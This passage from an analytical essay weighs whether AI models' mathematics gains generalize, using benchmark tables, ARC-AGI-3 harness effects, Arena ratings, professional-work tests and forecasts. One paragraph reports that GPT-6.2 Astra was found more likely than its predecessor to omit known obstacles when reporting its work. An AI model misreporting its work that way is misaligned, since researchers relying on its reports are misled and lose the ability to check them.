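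| Computer use | OSWorld 2.1 | – | – | – | 89.3% | Yes |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.8% | – | 74.2% | Yes |
| Software at the command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 44.5% | – | – | Yes |
| Software engineering | FrontierSWE v2 | – | – | – | 69.9% | Yes |
| Paid work | Vals Index, 6 October | 63.1% | – | – | – | No |
| Robotics | Ember-0 | – | – | 41% | – | No |

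A special-purpose program such as EQP would have a dash in every row, while these models do fairly well on most of the tests they have taken. Robotics is the weakest area in the table, though GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 41 percent is about twice the previous best.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the kind of test Chollet asked for. Each task is a turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels when run in the Provider Adapter harness. This result contradicted ARC Prize's hypothesis that even successful machines might need much more exploration than people.

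Astra's two scores differ because the harnesses preserved different amounts of its earlier work. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many of its failures in the Standard harness therefore probably happened because it lost track of what it had learned.

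GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement. News reports compared it with the 99.9 percent instead.

Astra's way of playing suggests why one model might be good at both theorems and puzzles. ARC Prize found that it turned the games into logical rules and tracked them in its own algebraic shorthand, much as a mathematician might formalize a problem. This should help in any situation that can be reduced to exact rules. But ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. These results therefore fit hypothesis C too.

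### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all of Bloom's problems in Epoch AI's test. If Astra solved some of them because it was more capable in general, it should also be better than Sol at most other things. OpenAI's launch table allows a rough check:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (research workflows) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
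| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics with known answers) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% | 6.9 |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
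| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

Astra beat Sol on every capability test for which OpenAI gave both scores, including computer-aided design and reading sheet music. A general improvement would produce this pattern. But OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and the gains are very uneven. Some are small because Sol was already near the maximum, but that can't explain LifeSciBench, where Sol scored 40 points below the maximum and Astra improved on it by less than one point.

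The launch table also includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside company's composite of many benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2 on it and Sol 60.9. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored higher than Astra, though neither solved any of Bloom's problems. The index may understate Astra's progress if some of its tests are nearly saturated. Still, scores on this broad index hardly rose from Sol, which solved none of the problems, to Astra, which solved several.

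### Equal in mathematics, unequal elsewhere

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also both scored 87.8 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, but their scores differed widely on two other benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 21.4 percent for Fable 5, and 31.4 percent on AutomationBench, compared with 17.4 percent for Fable 5.

A model that scores lower than others in mathematics can outperform them on other work. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest FrontierMath score, 73.2 percent, of the five models with a result in the launch table. But it beat Fable 5 by 55.5 to 48.7 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of multi-step professional assignments, and beat Astra by more than six points on Humanity's Last Exam.

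These reversals seem to conflict with the average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in Zhu's data. But his sample ranged from weak models to strong ones, and correlations shrink when all the models in a group are similarly good. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation within the smaller group is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation among all models, and k is the spread of mathematics scores in the smaller group divided by the spread among all models. With r = 0.79 and k = 1/3, the correlation within the smaller group, r′, is only about 0.39, so a mathematics score would be a poor guide to which of two leading models will do better office work.

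### Whether mathematics causes the other gains

Even if all the scores had risen together, this wouldn't show that learning mathematics had helped with the other work. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6.2 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". It also trained the model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If a company trains a model on both theorems and spreadsheets, both scores may rise even if neither kind of training helps with the other task.

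A controlled experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and another copy an equal amount of training in something else, then test both on work outside mathematics. If the first copy did better on law or biology, the difference would estimate the benefit of mathematics over the alternative training. The result would depend on what the second copy studied, since mathematics could look useful merely because the alternative was useless.

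Forecasters might not need a causal explanation if mathematics scores predict later scores in other fields. Testing this would require scores from at least two dates, to see whether a model family's mathematics score in spring improves a prediction of its law score in autumn. The prediction should already include the spring law score, because a developer whose models do well in every field will tend to keep doing well. Zhu used one leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, so his results can't show whether mathematics scores predict later law scores.

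Zhu also describes a comparison by Wan and colleagues (2026) of how well different benchmarks predict scores on GDPval, a test of professional work. Across ten models, benchmarks built around occupations predicted those scores at least as well as generic ones in most comparisons. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a test that resembles the job is probably a better predictor than a generic one.

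### Professional work and judgment

The models rank in a different order on independent tests of paid work than they do in mathematics. In October, GPT-6 Astra was third on Vals AI's index, behind Gemini 4 Argon (68.9 percent) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (67.0 percent).

GPT-6.2 Astra did better on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 domains, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall but found it bad at software engineering. If the tasks are spread evenly, each domain has about 19, so a domain score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. Kan and colleagues chose domains where they expect advanced models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. First place on GDPx is therefore good evidence of broad ability, but not of ability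 across the whole economy.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. The nine missing tasks are unlikely to explain the lead, because Fable would have had to average about 75 points higher on them than on the rest to match Astra's score.

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Fable 5.2 on a legal benchmark from Harvey. Law is one of Narayanan's examples of an open domain, but some legal work can be clearly specified and tested. Each assignment in the benchmark came with a detailed brief, and a model passed only if its work met every requirement. A lawyer who has to decide what a client needs doesn't start with a list of requirements.

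Users found GPT-6.2 Astra much weaker at judgment than at mathematics. thezvi collected comments from people who praised its mathematics, including one who had spent two months on a project with another model before Astra finished it. He thought it had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Every, a 30-person company, tried the model on its real work and considered it a step back for writing. These opinions come from people who chose to comment, so they don't show how common the problems are.

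Arena collects opinions more systematically by having users vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of its rankings, shows no OpenAI model in the overall top ten for the week ending 29 November. GPT-6.2 Astra may not yet have had enough votes to qualify, but GPT-6 Astra had been available since September. Fable 5.2 scored 1502, almost the same as the much older Claude Opus 4.6 at 1503.

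The ranking makes the differences look larger than they are. On the usual formula for such ratings, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The leader on Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 26 points ahead of the tenth model, so it should win only about 54 percent of comparisons between the two. People also vote partly on style. Arena is weak evidence that the best mathematical models are bad at everyday questions, but it suggests that their recent gains in mathematics haven't made their everyday answers much more popular.

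### Research with less clearly defined goals

GPT-6 Astra's skill in mathematics does carry over to research in other fields that consists largely of proving things. One of the physics problems that Li and colleagues collected concerns Linus Pauling's method for estimating residual entropy, the disorder left in a material at absolute zero. The task was to determine whether the method's error vanishes as each point in a network gains more neighbours, regardless of the network's size. Two other models solved only special cases. Astra gave a bound that didn't depend on the network's size, and all four AI judges accepted its solution.

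AI did worse when it had to produce a whole piece of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The same model had resolved 30 percent of the number-sequence conjectures in OEIS Open, so it could settle many obscure open problems and still fail to turn a research question into work that specialists would accept. Two cases are too few to show how often it would fail, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach.

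OpenAI has a more favourable view of its own systems. In September it said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. People also still set the company's research priorities.

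GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In mathematics, a proof checker would reject a proof with a missing step, whatever the model said about it. A researcher reading a model's report on an experiment may have no such check, so such omissions do more harm there.

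A dispute about an enzyme system shows how hard it can be to judge AI's contribution in laboratory science. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover the system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have made a useful contribution, but the case is poor evidence that it can make a biological discovery without people who already know where to look.

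### One cause or several

One model improved at theorems, puzzles, computer use and professional tasks in a single release, which is the simplest argument that the gains have a common cause. A developer that had only found a better way to train theorem provers would not expect higher scores for reading sheet music. Some shared improvement in reasoning, memory or persistence is very plausible.

Klainerman argues that models will keep improving wherever someone can score their output, but that this success won't carry over to choosing worthwhile goals or inventing new frameworks. Developers improve models, he says, by giving them an objective, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and nobody can write down the objective that would lead to the discovery of calculus or the theory of evolution. He accepts that optimization can produce unexpected abilities, but only within the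 space of possibilities that people have set up. One objection is that nobody knows how large that space is for a model trained on most of what people have written.

The difference between checkable and uncheckable work explains some of the results well, especially the contrast between Astra's proofs and the complaints about its judgment. But it doesn't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at software on GDPx, since software is among the easiest kinds of work to check. Some of the results probably also depend on what each company chose to train for. If so, a company could close some of the gaps by collecting better training material.

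### What forecasters did with the results

Litt made one of the clearest revisions to a forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him on a bet he made in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. He offered odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone at least 75 percent confident of winning. By February 2026, he expected to lose the bet.

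His odds against AI had therefore fallen from at least 3 to 1 to less than even, months before the unit distance result. But the bet is only about mathematics papers, so its outcome wouldn't settle how AI does elsewhere. AI's mathematical capabilities could be jagged for a long time, according to the headline of his interview with Epoch AI a month earlier. That view is compatible with expecting AI to produce excellent papers.

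Forecasts of general AI are harder to connect with particular mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so even complete mastery of mathematics would meet only a small part of the requirement. In late July, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, which uses a different definition, was October 2032. All these forecasts came before Astra's release and the Riemann proof, so they can't show whether those results changed anyone's forecast.

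Mathematicians disagree about how far to extrapolate, even within mathematics. Klainerman reports that Tsimerman predicted in a July lecture that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, proposing conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. He points out that a proof of a major conjecture may depend on a new concept, a powerful extension of known methods or a computation previously out of reach, and that each supports a different forecast. New concepts should matter most for predicting when AI will invent new theories, while skill at extending known methods may matter more for predicting when it will automate software work.
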